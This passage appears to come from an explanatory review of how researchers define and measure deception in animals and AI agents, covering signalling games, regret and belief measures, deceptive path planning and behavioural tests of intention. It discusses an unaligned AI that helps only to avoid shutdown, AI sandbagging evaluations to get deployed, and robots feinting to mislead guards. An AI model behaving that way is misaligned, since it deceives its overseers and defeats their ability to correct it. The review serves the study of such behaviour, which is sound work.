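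An amphibious caller deceives the male by Skyrms's definition. Her call raises the probability of a false state, "terrestrial", from 1/3 to 1/2, which amounts to log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits, of misinformation. She gets a payoff of 10, whereas a fully informed male would have chosen the water and left her with 2. He gets 8 when he could have had 10.

### Half-truths

The same call raised the probability of the true state, "amphibious", by just as much. Fallis and Lewis compare this to a shell game. A ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find it empty. Your probabilities shift from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0, just as the male's did. You have learned something, and it would be strange to say that seeing the empty cup misled you. Ruling out one possibility makes the others more probable, including any false ones, so Skyrms's definition treats ordinary partial information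 as misinformation.

Artiga and Paternotte report that Gregory McWhirter raises a similar objection. If a whole population uses one signal for two states, targets have learned that it covers both, and nobody is misusing it. McWhirter therefore counts a signaller as deceptive only if it uses the signal differently from the average member of the population.

Fallis and Lewis propose a different repair, under which a signal misleads only if it makes the target's probabilities less accurate overall. Philosophers disagree about how to measure accuracy, but Fallis and Lewis report that the proposed measures give the same result for the shared call. One measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, so a lower score means greater accuracy. When an amphibious female gives the shared call, the male's score falls from 0.67 to 0.50, so he is not misled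 under this definition.

Now suppose terrestrial and amphibious females each have their own call but use the other type's call two times in nine. A male that hears the terrestrial call from an amphibious female gives "terrestrial" a probability of 7/9 and "amphibious" only 2/9. His Brier score worsens from 0.67 to 1.21, so the call misleads him. He goes to the beach, and she gets a payoff of 10. Fallis and Lewis count the call as deceptive because it belongs to an equilibrium in which she could not do better. This is debatable. Mixing the calls keeps males uncertain enough to choose the beach, but on any one occasion her own call would also have brought him there and earned her the same payoff.

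In *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, Godfrey-Smith (2012) counts a use of a signal as deceptive if it would undermine the signalling were it to become more common. Fallis and Lewis use the same mating calls as a counterexample. However often amphibious females gave the terrestrial call, males that heard it would still choose the beach. But if amphibious females gave their own call more than eight times in nine, males would respond to it by choosing the water. Godfrey-Smith's test would therefore classify the accurate call as the deceptive one.

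The accuracy requirement has an awkward consequence for one of Skyrms's main examples, a predatory firefly of the genus *Photuris*. The female flashes the mating signal of another genus, lures a male and eats him. At equilibrium, the flash rules out the possibility that no female is there, but it leaves the relative probabilities of a mate and a predator unchanged. The male's probabilities have become more accurate, so Fallis and Lewis conclude that the flash is sneaky but no longer deceptive, which many biologists would find hard to accept.

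### Accidents, and deception that costs nothing

Skyrms requires that the signaller benefit, so that a signal that misleads only by accident will not count as deceptive. Fallis and Lewis describe a game in which an accidental signal still meets Skyrms's conditions. Half the females are terrestrial and half amphibious, and an amphibious female sometimes gives a call that is twice as common among terrestrial ones. The call lowers the probability that she is amphibious from 1/2 to 1/3. She gets 4 and the male gets 0, whereas if he had known her type, she would have got 0 and he would have got 10.

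However, she has another call, which both types use equally often, that would earn her 12 and mislead nobody. The misleading call earns less than the 4.5 she averages over all her calls, so it would become rarer in a standard model of evolution, where signals spread if they earn more than average. It may just be a mistake. Fallis and Lewis add that the misleading call could be deceptive if these females had previously always revealed their type, because the new mixture of calls would then be an improvement.

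Skyrms's comparison with a fully informed target can also miss deception. In another of Fallis and Lewis's games, an amphibious female has only two calls. One misleads the male about her type and gives her a payoff of 5, while the other gives her 2, so the misleading call spreads. Under Skyrms's definition, she does not benefit from misleading him, because she would get 10 if he knew the truth. But neither call would have revealed her type, so she could not have gotten 10, and Fallis and Lewis reasonably count the misleading call as deception.

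Artiga and Paternotte also drop the requirement that the target lose something. White lies can benefit the person who hears them, and the target's loss doesn't explain why a signaller sends the signal. They give the example of Yeroen, a chimpanzee that hurt his hand in a fight with a rival, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp led Nikkie to leave him alone, it deceived Nikkie, whether or not Nikkie would have benefited from attacking again.

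### Deception as a function

Artiga and Paternotte also drop the requirement that the signaller benefit. People sometimes tell lies that help others but harm the liar, and an animal could in principle do the same. They imagine monkeys that use the alarm call for one predator to warn of another. The call gives false information about which predator is near and exposes the caller to danger, but it saves the caller's relatives. Fallis and Lewis would still say the signaller benefits, because they include benefits to its genes.

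Artiga and Paternotte use function to separate deception from error. By function they mean the effect that explains why something exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. They define a trait or behaviour as deceptive if it misinforms a target, or keeps the target from learning something, and doing so is its function. An alarm call given in error misinforms but isn't deceptive, because misinforming isn't why animals have alarm calls. A function can come from natural selection or from someone's intention, so the definition covers both insects and people. It also covers camouflage, which many biologists would not call a signal.

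*Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) gives a later version, in which a deceptive trait must partially copy something else, such as a twig. The trait's function must be to put the target in the state of mind that a real twig would produce, except that the content is false. The target must be able to represent things, though this ability can be very simple. This version therefore requires attributing mental states to the target but not to the signaller.

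Training by reward presumably gives behaviour a function, much as natural selection does. If a robot's feints became frequent because they sent guards the wrong way, their function is to mislead guards. An investigator would need to know the robot's training history to identify this function. Another robot might take the same route because it once had to avoid an obstacle there, and its detour would not have the function of misleading guards.

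### The shutdown game

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, give a functional definition of deception for causal games. The definition compares what the target does with what the target would do if it could observe the truth. They illustrate it with a shutdown game in which an AI system is the signaller and a human is the target.

The AI is aligned with human preferences (V = 1) or unaligned (V = −1), with equal probability, and it knows which. It then helps humans (D_S = 1) or does not (D_S = −1). The human sees only this choice, and either leaves the AI running (D_T = 1) or shuts it down (D_T = −1). Their utilities are

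U_S = V × D_S + 10 × D_T for the AI, and

U_T = V × D_T for the human.

An aligned AI prefers to help and an unaligned one prefers not to, but both care ten times as much about avoiding shutdown. The human wants to shut down only unaligned AIs.

If the AI helped only when it was aligned, the human would do best to shut down any AI that didn't help. An unaligned AI would then get 1 − 10 = −9 if it refused to help and −1 + 10 = 9 if it helped. The AI therefore always helps, and the human never shuts it down. This is a pooling equilibrium, like the one in the war game, except that here aligned and unaligned AIs are equally likely.

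The definition of deception builds on two simpler incentives. The signaller has an *influence incentive* over a variable if some worse policy would have changed that variable, whatever best responses the other agents made. In the shutdown game, the worse policy is to help only when aligned. A human responding optimally to that policy would shut the AI down half the time, but at the equilibrium the human never does. The AI therefore has an influence incentive over the human's decision.

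The next step adds an arrow to the graph so that the target can observe the relevant variable, here the AI's type. The signaller has a *signalling incentive* if it has an incentive to influence the target's decision in the original game but has no such incentive at any equilibrium of the altered game. A human who could see the AI's type would shut down the unaligned systems and no others, whatever the systems did. The AI can therefore influence the human only when the human doesn't know its type. This gives the AI a signalling incentive, even though always helping conveys nothing about its type.

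The signaller has a *deception incentive* if it has a signalling incentive and the target's decision at the equilibrium differs from the best decision the target could make after observing the truth, with the other agents' policies held fixed. The human leaves every AI running but would shut down the unaligned ones if it could identify them, so the AI has an incentive to deceive the human about its type.

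Ward and colleagues connect this with truthfulness. They call a policy *truthful* about a variable if the target acts as though it had observed the variable, whatever best responses the other agents make. They prove that in a two-player game at equilibrium, a signaller with a signalling incentive has a deception incentive if and only if its policy is not truthful. The theorem doesn't extend to more players, because a policy that conveys the truth at the actual equilibrium is still not truthful if it would fail to do so under some other best responses. They also prove that truthful policies are best for the target when the signaller affects the target's utility only through the target's decision. In the shutdown game, the human's average utility is 1 if the AI is truthful and 0 if it always helps.

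### Incentives without a motive

The definition doesn't require the signaller to gain from the deception, although the word "incentive" suggests it does. In another of their examples, an AI knows whether a diamond is still in a vault, and its reward depends only on the accuracy of its predictions. It reports the diamond's location in coordinates that the human can't understand, so the human has to guess. If the AI reported the location plainly, the human would always be right. This example meets all the conditions for a deception incentive, even though the AI gains nothing from the human's ignorance. Searcy and Nowicki would not count it as deception because the human's response doesn't benefit the AI. Fallis and Lewis would not either, because the report doesn't change the human's probabilities.

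The definition can even apply when the signaller doesn't know the truth. Suppose an AI whose goal is to prevent nuclear launches can block an intelligence report without reading it. The human wants to launch only if the report predicts an attack. If the probability of an attack is 0.4, the human won't launch without the report but would launch four times in ten after reading it. The AI therefore blocks the report and has an incentive to deceive the human about what the report predicts. If the probability is 0.6, the human would launch without the report, so the AI lets it through and has no incentive to deceive.

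Ward and colleagues see this breadth as both a strength and a weakness. Passing such a strict test gives strong assurance that a system isn't deceptive in any of these ways. But they also want to separate intentional deception from side effects, as the later definition based on belief and intention does. A definition based on honesty, which requires an agent to signal accurately only what it has observed, would exclude the blocked report. However, they warn that an agent could meet a standard of honesty and still deceive others by manipulating its own beliefs.

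The definition also applies to an equilibrium rather than a single episode. In the shutdown game, the AI follows the same policy whether or not it is aligned, and the incentive is a property of that whole policy. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish cases where an unaligned AI escapes shutdown from cases where an aligned AI helps. The intention-based definition distinguishes them because it is applied to each setting separately.

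An agent halfway through training may not have reached an equilibrium, in which case the definition doesn't determine whether its feints are deceptive, even if they already fool its guard. The same is true of the amphibious female's misleading call while it is still spreading. Games with hidden information also often have many equilibria, and Ward and colleagues had not yet decided which ones to treat as rational.

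### The moth and the planner

Functional definitions let researchers study deception without first settling whether machines have minds. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses one even for systems that can talk, because researchers still disagree about whether it is useful to attribute intentions to such systems.

The drawback of Artiga and Paternotte's definition is that it puts very different deceivers in the same class. A peppered moth resembles the bark it rests on, while a planner works out where a guard will look and goes elsewhere. Both count as deceivers if they succeed, although only the planner can adjust to its target. Smith and colleagues are interested only in deceivers like the planner, because many of the risks they worry about involve strategic reasoning. For example, an AI might deliberately do badly on an evaluation because it expects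 a poor result to get it deployed.

Functionalists can reply that human deception works the same way. Krstić, in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, argues that people deceive only if the function of their behaviour is to mislead, and that they usually intend to mislead but need not intend it or even be aware of it. On this view, planning is one of several ways behaviour can acquire that function. Artiga and Paternotte add that it is often hard to tell whether a monkey's deceptive act is intentional, so a definition that depends on intention may leave such cases unclassified.

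This is a good defence of the functional definition as an account of what deception is. But someone guarding against the robot also needs to know why it feints, to predict what it will do when the guard's habits change.

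## How can deception be given a number?

The definitions so far sort behaviour into deceptive and not deceptive. Working out which of two robots misleads its guard more, or penalising a robot for misleading during training, requires a measure of degree. Researchers have proposed several such measures, which differ mainly in what they compare.

### The target's reward with and without the signal

*Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) starts with the example of a seller describing a house to a buyer. It argues against measuring deception by simply counting the seller's false statements. The seller has to leave some things out, and true statements can still mislead. A false statement can also bring a badly mistaken buyer closer to the truth or lead to a better choice.

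They therefore measure what happens to the target. The target starts with prior beliefs, updates them using its own model of how the signaller behaves, and takes the action that then looks best. Its regret is

regret = (expected reward from acting on the prior) − (expected reward after the signal),

summed over the steps of the interaction. The signaller is deceptive if the regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. The formula printed in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, which would make helpful signallers deceptive, but the text makes the intended sign clear.

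The signal can be a movement instead of a sentence. Suppose a guard gets 1 for standing at the exit a robot uses and 0 otherwise. The guard thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the robot will use the right-hand exit and would stand there, but the robot feints left, the guard follows, and the robot leaves on the right. The guard's regret is 1. A second guard assigns a probability of 0.7 to the left-hand exit. The same feint strengthens this guard's false belief, but its regret is 0 because it would have stood on the left anyway.

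Abdulhai and colleagues cover the second case by using the accuracy of the target's beliefs as the "reward". If the second guard's probability for the true exit falls from 0.3 to 0.1, its *belief regret* is 0.2, while its *task regret*, the loss in ordinary reward, is zero.

To see which version matches ordinary judgement, the researchers asked 50 people to rate exchanges for deceptiveness from 1 to 5. Each person rated ten exchanges in each of three scenarios, giving 1,500 ratings in all. The table shows how each measure correlates with these ratings. It also shows the correlation for GPT-4, which did best overall of three language models asked to judge the exchanges.

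| Scenario | Task regret | Belief regret | Combined regret | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Belief regret matched the ratings better than task regret in every scenario, so people seem to judge deception more by what the target comes to believe than by what it loses. The combined measure did best, but the researchers fitted it by regression, so some of its advantage is to be expected. It still explains only about 14 per cent of the variation in the nutrition ratings. People rated sentences that a language model had written from the signaller's actions, so the study doesn't show how people judge misleading movement.

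Regret can disappear when it is averaged over many situations. A target that knows the signaller's policy and updates correctly can't lose on average by seeing the signal, because it could always ignore the signal. Its average regret is therefore zero or negative, even if some signals mislead it badly. To find those signals, the analyst has to calculate regret separately for each situation. Average regret can be positive only if the target misunderstands the signaller, for instance by taking every signal at face value.

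The measure also does not account for why the signaller acted. A robot that misleads the guard because its map is outdated scores as high as one that does so on purpose.

### Beliefs compared with the truth

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose a measure called belief misalignment. They divide the state of the world into separate facts, each worth 1 if true and 0 if false, and add up how far the target's beliefs are from these values. Belief misalignment is the increase in this total over the conversation, divided by the number of things the signaller said.

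Suppose a house has a garden but no garage, and the buyer starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. The distance from the truth is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. After two remarks from the seller, the buyer gives the garden 0.8 and the garage 0.9, so the distance is 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. Belief misalignment is (1.1 − 1.0) / 2 = 0.05. The score is low because the truth about the garden offsets most of the falsehood about the garage. It would be just as low if the buyer cared only about the garage. The 2024 paper had left open the related question of whether it is deceptive to make someone's beliefs slightly worse overall but better on the points that affect their reward.

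The 2025 paper compares belief misalignment with four other measures. One of them, "deceptive regret", is the size of the change in the target's beliefs. It differs from the 2024 comparison of rewards, and it doesn't distinguish a buyer who learns the truth from one who is misled. Twenty people rated 60 dialogues, and their ratings correlated at 0.788 with belief misalignment, 0.738 with the size of the belief change, and 0.609 with a count of false statements. The gap between the first two is small for 60 dialogues. Perhaps most of the large belief changes in these dialogues were misleading, which would make the size of a change a fair guide to its direction.

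The researchers also used belief misalignment as a penalty when training a language model to sell houses. The trained model scored 0.11 on this measure, against 0.49 for a comparable model with ordinary instruction training. Its task reward was also lower, 0.40 against 0.53, though both varied widely between dialogues. Because the researchers used the same measure to train and test the model, the model may have learned to mislead in ways the measure misses.

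Much of this carries over to agents that act without words. An investigator still needs a list of facts, such as which exit the robot will use, and an estimate of what the target believes about them before and after the robot moves. In the dialogues, a language model estimated those beliefs. For a moving agent, a mathematical model of the target can be used instead. The count of false statements doesn't carry over, because the agent makes no statements.

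Words in a house sale affect only the buyer's beliefs, but a robot's actions also change its surroundings. If the robot locks a door on its way, the guard's reward may fall even though no one was misled. To separate the effect of the locked door from the effect of deception, the investigator can compare the guard with one that faces the same locked door but can't see the robot.

The other adjustment is to measure the guard's beliefs when it has to choose an exit. Belief misalignment compares only the guard's beliefs at the beginning and the end, and by the end of a feint the robot has usually arrived at its true goal in full view. If the guard began with even odds, its beliefs are then more accurate than at the start, and the feint counts as helpful.

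### What an observer infers from a path

Path-planning researchers calculate an observer's beliefs at every step. In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, the observer has a prior probability P(G) for each possible goal G. When the agent has moved from its starting point s₀ to a position s, the observer's new probability for G is proportional to

P(G) × exp[V_G(s) − V_G(s₀)].

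V_G(s) is the value of being at s for an agent whose goal is G, which is roughly the negative of the remaining path cost to G. The difference between the two values is therefore the agent's progress towards G.

Suppose the true goal is five steps up and five to the right, a decoy is five up and five to the left, and each step costs 1. The observer initially assigns the true goal and the decoy equal probability. The table shows three ways to take the first three steps.

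| First three steps | Probability of the true goal | Exaggeration cost | Ambiguity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, right, up | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.76 |
| Up, up, up | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Up, left, up | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

A deceptive planner tries to minimize one of these costs. The exaggeration cost is 1 plus the probability of the true goal, minus the probability of the likeliest false goal. It ranges from 0, when the observer is certain of a false goal, to 2, when the observer is certain of the true one. The ambiguity cost is the sum of the differences in probability between each pair of goals, with each pair counted once here, so it is 0 when all the goals are equally likely.

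The ambiguity cost measures how far the observer has narrowed down the possibilities, rightly or wrongly. It doesn't depend on which goal is the true one, so it is the same for the honest path and the feint. A low ambiguity cost is therefore evidence of hiding, which counts as deception only on the broader definitions. A low exaggeration cost shows that the observer is confident of something false. The noncommittal path is also shorter than the feint, since after three steps the noncommittal agent is as close to its true goal as the honest one, while the feinting agent is two steps further away.

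Both costs treat all false beliefs alike, including those the observer can't act on. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* therefore proposes measures that depend on what the observer does next. Suppose the observer can block one of two corridors, which adds six steps to the route to the goal on that side but not the other. After the feint, the observer blocks the left corridor and expects to delay the agent by 0.88 × 6 = 5.3 steps, but the agent is going right and isn't delayed. After the noncommittal path, the observer expects a delay of only 3 steps, whichever corridor it blocks.

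The paper uses the delay the observer expects as a counterpart to ambiguity and the delay the agent actually suffers as a counterpart to exaggeration. A planner that minimises actual delay gains nothing by heading towards a decoy unless this changes which corridor the observer blocks. The measures also show when deception matters. On one test grid, the observer's beliefs and the agent's costs were most sensitive between steps 1 and 5, and on another between steps 19 and 30.

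All of these calculations assume that the observer expects agents to head for their goals. A guard that has often seen this robot feint may take a move to the left as evidence that it is going right. The exaggeration cost would then indicate successful deception even though the guard wasn't fooled.

### Low predictability

In *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026) score an agent's deception by how poorly an outsider could predict its actions. After each episode, they train a simple model, called a surrogate, to predict the agent's action from its situation, and test it on steps left out of its training data. If the surrogate is right a fraction A of the time, the agent's deception score is 1 − A. During training, the agent's reward falls as the surrogate's accuracy rises.

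This score doesn't measure false beliefs, so it can be high without deception. If an agent picks one of four moves at random, any predictor will be right only about 25 per cent of the time and the score will be about 0.75, even though random movement need not mislead anyone.

The score can also be low when an agent is deceptive. If a robot always feints left and then goes right, the surrogate can learn to predict almost every step, but a guard meeting the robot for the first time would still be fooled. In the war game, the signaller always defends, so a surrogate would predict its actions perfectly and the score would be 0, even though a weak signaller deceives the target under the intention-based definition.

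Shymanski and colleagues checked whether their score merely reflects randomness. They gave different agents different penalties for being predictable. Across all the agents, the correlation between randomness and the score was about 0.50, but it fell to 0.017 when the researchers controlled for the size of the penalty. Among episodes with the same penalty, it was never stronger than 0.17. They also added noise to an ordinary agent until it was as random as one trained to resist prediction, and the noisy agent still scored lower than the trained one.

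These checks are good evidence that the trained agents are hard to predict for some reason other than randomness, but they don't show that anyone acquired a false belief. In the grid environment, the surrogate is a decision tree that predicts a move after at most three yes-or-no tests. It can distinguish at most eight kinds of situation, so it could also fail to predict an honest agent with a complicated policy.

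The surrogate isn't the agent's opponent either. In the second environment, a minnow tries to get past a shark that always steers towards the minnow's current position. The shark doesn't respond to where the minnow is going, so on the behavioural definition it has no belief, true or false, about the minnow's destination. The researchers also use the term "strategic opacity", which is a more accurate description of what they measure than "deception".

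### Whether the signal informs, and whether the target uses it

An investigator can also ask whether a signal carries any information and whether the target responds to it. Tests for both come from research on emergent communication, in which agents learn to communicate using symbols that initially mean nothing. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) say that an agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. It shows *positive listening* if another agent's message changes its behaviour.

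Researchers trained agents on simple games with a message channel and found signalling without listening, in which the messages carried information about what the sender would do next but the other agent ignored them. The researchers attribute this pattern to the task and the design of the agents' networks, which can produce informative messages as a by-product. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, also warns that an informative signal does not guarantee communication, since the receiver may be ignoring it.

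One earlier method measured listening by comparing one agent's messages with the other's actions across many games. Lowe and colleagues describe a case in which this method fails. The first agent always announces its move truthfully, and the second always makes the best reply. But the payoffs change at random between games, so after any given message the second agent takes each of its two actions about half the time. Averaged over the games, its actions look unrelated to the messages, even though it uses every one.

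They therefore propose measuring the *causal influence of communication*. The investigator holds the situation fixed, changes the message, and sees how the other agent's choice changes. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak demand and adds a stricter version that specifies how sensitive the listener must be. Under the original definition, an agent that reacts to only one message still counts as listening.

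For an agent without words, the message is a visible action. In the war game, the signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so there is no positive signalling about its strength, but the target is listening, because it would attack if it saw a retreat. This is the opposite of the pattern Lowe and colleagues found. Their algorithm for causal influence would not detect the listening, because it weights each message by how often the signaller sends it, and this signaller never retreats. An investigator would have to stage a retreat to see how the target responds.

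Neither positive signalling nor positive listening distinguishes true signals from false ones. If the signaller in the betting game always showed the next number up, its signal would carry full information about the number drawn, and a target that knew the rule would win every bet. Positive listening is a useful preliminary test, since a signal that can't affect the target can't deceive it. Some definitions of deception don't require positive signalling, as the war game shows.

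### Four definitions applied to two games

The table applies two yes-or-no definitions and two numerical measures to two cases. In the war game, a weak signaller defends, and in the betting game, a signaller shows the wrong number. The last row uses Skyrms's measure of information.

| Definition | What it compares | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-based | The signaller's policy with an honest one, if the target's response were guaranteed | Deception | Deception |
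| Incentive-based | The target's decision with the one it would make if it observed the truth | Deception | Deception |
| Regret against the prior | The target's reward after the signal with its reward from acting on the prior | No deception (regret 0) | Deception (regret 1/3) |
| Information in the signal | The probability of the true state after the signal with its probability before | No deception (0 bits) | Deception (−1.74 bits) |

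In the war game, the target assigns a probability of 0.9 to the signaller being strong both before and after seeing a defence, so it holds off with or without the signal. When the signaller is weak, the target gets 0 either way. Measures that compare the target before and after the signal therefore show no difference.

The other two definitions use different comparisons. On the intention-based definition, a weak signaller deceives because it would retreat if it were safe from attack whatever it did. On the incentive-based definition, it deceives because the target would attack if it could observe the signaller's weakness, and an honest signaller would have revealed that weakness.

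In the betting game, suppose the number is 0 and the signaller shows 1. The target's probability for 0 falls from 1/3 to 0.1, a change of log₂ 0.3, or −1.74 bits, while its probability for 1 rises to 0.9. The target bets on 1 and loses. A random bet would have won a third of the time, so the target's regret is 1/3. The signaller also gains from the misinformation at the target's expense, as Skyrms's definition of deception requires. The signaller intends the target to bet on 1, so the intention-based definition applies too. The incentive-based definition also applies, though to the signaller's whole policy, because the target would have bet on 0 if it had seen the number.

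The averaging problem also appears in this game. The target wins 90 per cent of its bets with the signal and a third without it, so its average regret over all the draws is about −0.57. By this measure, a signaller that sometimes deceives counts as altruistic.

*Deception by Design* (2015) studies signalling games in which sending a signal does not lower the sender's payoff. It relates pooling equilibria to deceptive behaviour and partially separating equilibria to partly truthful behaviour. It relates separating equilibria, in which each type sends its own signal, to truthful behaviour. If this classification extends to the war game, where signalling does lower the sender's payoff, always defending is deceptive. The betting game falls between deceptive and truthful.

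An analyst can also use regret to detect deception in the war game by taking honesty as the baseline and ignoring the prior. If a weak signaller were honest, it would retreat, and the target would attack and get 1. The target's regret is therefore 1 when the signaller is weak and 0.1 on average. But this baseline makes the signaller responsible for informing the target, which is easier to justify for a robot that works for the guard than for one trying to get past the guard.

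## How can intention be tested from behaviour alone?

A robot's score on any of these measures does not show why it misled the guard. The definition of intention for causal games covers reasons, but applying it requires knowing the agent's utilities and its model of the world, and an investigator with a trained robot usually knows neither. Researchers have proposed two tests that rely on the agent's choices instead. In one, the investigator guarantees that the suspected aim will be achieved whatever the agent does, and watches whether the agent changes its policy. In the other, the investigator compares the agent's choices with the best and worst ways of achieving that aim.

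### Guaranteeing the outcome

Suppose a robot has been swinging left before leaving by the right-hand exit, and then the guard openly walks to the left-hand exit before the robot moves. If the robot heads straight for the right-hand exit, it had probably been swinging left to send the guard to the left-hand one. If it still swings left, it probably has some other reason that is enough on its own to make it do so.

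In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. They represent an adaptive agent as a *policy oracle*, written Γ, which gives the policy the agent would follow under each change an investigator might make to its environment. The investigator notes the agent's usual policy, then fixes the suspected outcome at the value it has under that policy. The agent *behaviourally intends* the outcome if

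Γ(environment) ≠ Γ(environment with the outcome guaranteed).

The subjective definition's rules on combining outcomes and settings, including minimality, still apply. But the investigator no longer has to know the agent's utilities or choose a reference policy, because the agent reveals the alternative by switching to it.

Ward and colleagues prove that behavioural and subjective intention coincide when an agent meets two conditions. It must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it maximises its expected utility under every possible intervention. It must also prefer its usual policy to the alternative only when the usual policy yields strictly more utility.

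The guarantee only fixes outcomes that the usual policy would have produced anyway, so it doesn't change what that policy earns. The proof depends on this. If a robustly optimal agent switches to the alternative policy under the guarantee, the alternative must now be at least as good, which is what subjective intention requires. Conversely, if the guarantee makes the alternative strictly better, an optimal agent will switch to it.

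The second condition requires the signaller to return to honesty when misleading gains it nothing. In the betting game, every signal earns the signaller the same amount once the target's bet is guaranteed. Without the condition, an optimal signaller could keep sending the misleading signal, and the test would miss its intention.

Robust optimality is a much stronger assumption. A robot trained only with sighted, mobile guards may never have had to respond to a guard who has already chosen an exit. It might keep swinging left out of habit, and the test would miss an intention that shaped the habit. Or it might stop in confusion, and the test would count this as a change of policy and therefore as evidence of intention. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition can ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems. For example, a thermostat turns the heating off when something else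 warms the room. They consider the definition more appropriate for systems that are better modelled as rational agents.

### Two agents that reach the coin

Ward and colleagues apply their definition to two agents that play CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player collects a coin and avoids enemies and obstacles. The player starts at the left end of each level, and the coin is normally at the right end. One agent trained only on levels like this, while the other trained on levels where the coin's location varied widely.

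On a normal level, both agents run right and reach the coin, so watching them play wouldn't show whether either intended to get it. In earlier experiments, Langosco di Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. The first agent carried on to the end of the level even when they put the coin directly in front of it, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. The second agent went for the coin wherever it was instead of running to the end, so it did intend to get it.

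The experiment on the first agent shows only that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own for running to the end. Ward and colleagues note that an investigator should in theory check every minimal set of outcomes that includes getting the coin, which is infeasible. Ten candidate outcomes already form 1,023 non-empty sets, before considering settings. The same limit applies to the feinting robot. If it swings left both to mislead the guard and to pass a charging point, and either reason would be enough, guaranteeing the guard's position won't change its route.

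### When the guarantee changes something else

Ward and colleagues also report a case in which their test seems to give the wrong answer. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Because guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed the model's behaviour, a naive reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives.

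Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the French text as instructions for C-4 until the user named it. It would then resemble Louis, in an example from philosophy, who is on his way to kill his uncle when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. On this interpretation the test gives the wrong answer because the investigator's causal model differs from the agent's. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, and the extra sentence made it prioritise avoiding harm over being helpful. They allow that the teaching may then have been intentional. This second interpretation seems to me to support the definition less than they suggest, since a change in the agent's goals could produce the same refusal whether or not it had wanted the user to learn anything.

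The problem also arises without language. Blindfolding a guard also slows the guard down, and the robot may change its route because a slow guard blocks the corridor for longer. One remedy is a control, like those used with animals, that makes the same visible change without guaranteeing the outcome, such as a blindfold the guard can see through. Ward and colleagues ran a similar control on GPT-4, after giving it the goal of making a user say "banana". It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted but continued when the user mentioned an apple, so it was not simply reacting to any mention of fruit.

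A trained network with a fixed policy can respond to a guarantee only through what it observes. A robot that has not noticed where the guard is will therefore keep feinting, even if its only aim was to mislead the guard.

### Comparing an agent with the best and worst policies

An investigator cannot always stage a new situation, particularly after an accident. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues developed a method for examining an event that has already happened in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023). The method requires the agent's policy and a model of the environment that gives the probability of each action leading from one state to another. The environment includes any other agents, such as a guard.

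From any state, the investigator calculates three probabilities that the event will occur: P_max if the agent followed the policy most likely to bring it about, P_min if it followed the policy least likely to, and P_agent under its actual policy. The *scope of agency* is the difference the agent could make:

σ = P_max − P_min.

The *intention-quotient* is the agent's position within that range:

ρ = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

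Suppose the event is that the guard goes to the left-hand exit. From the robot's current position, the best lure would succeed with probability 0.9, the worst with 0.1, and the robot's policy with 0.7. The scope of agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the intention-quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75.

A *trace* is a sequence of states, such as the steps leading up to a collision. Its scope of agency is the average over those states. Its intention-quotient is also an average, but weighted by scope of agency, so states in which the agent could do little count less. If one state has a scope of agency of 0.8 and a quotient of 0.75, and the robot's next state has a scope of 0.1 and a quotient of 0, the quotient for the two together is (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.9 = 0.67, compared with about 0.38 for an unweighted average.

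The investigator also sets thresholds. Cano Córdoba and colleagues require a scope of agency of at least 0.5 before reaching any verdict. They count a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. When they cannot reach a verdict from a trace, they generate *counterfactual scenarios*, in which similar events unfold under different conditions, and average the results. If a guard ignores the robot entirely, the scope of agency is zero and no verdict is possible, which agrees with how the causal-game definition treats a target that ignores the signal.

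A deceiver can stop trying once it has succeeded. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends the method, allows for this in its definition of commitment. From some point onwards, the agent's quotient must stay high while the event is feasible but not yet almost certain. A robot could meet this definition if it lures the guard left until the guard can't get back in time, then turns right.

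### The car and the pedestrian

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing. The road is slippery, and a parked truck blocks the car's view. The car can brake, accelerate or coast, and the model has about 120,000 states. The comparison leaves out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because any normal driver would look dangerous compared with a car that never moves.

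On the original trace, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope of agency only 0.18. The car had behaved almost as if it were trying to hit the pedestrian, but on that road even the most careful policy could have done little to prevent the collision. The researchers therefore varied the position and strength of the slippery patch, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck was there. They kept only the traces that still ended in a collision and checked what the car's policy would do in the states along them.

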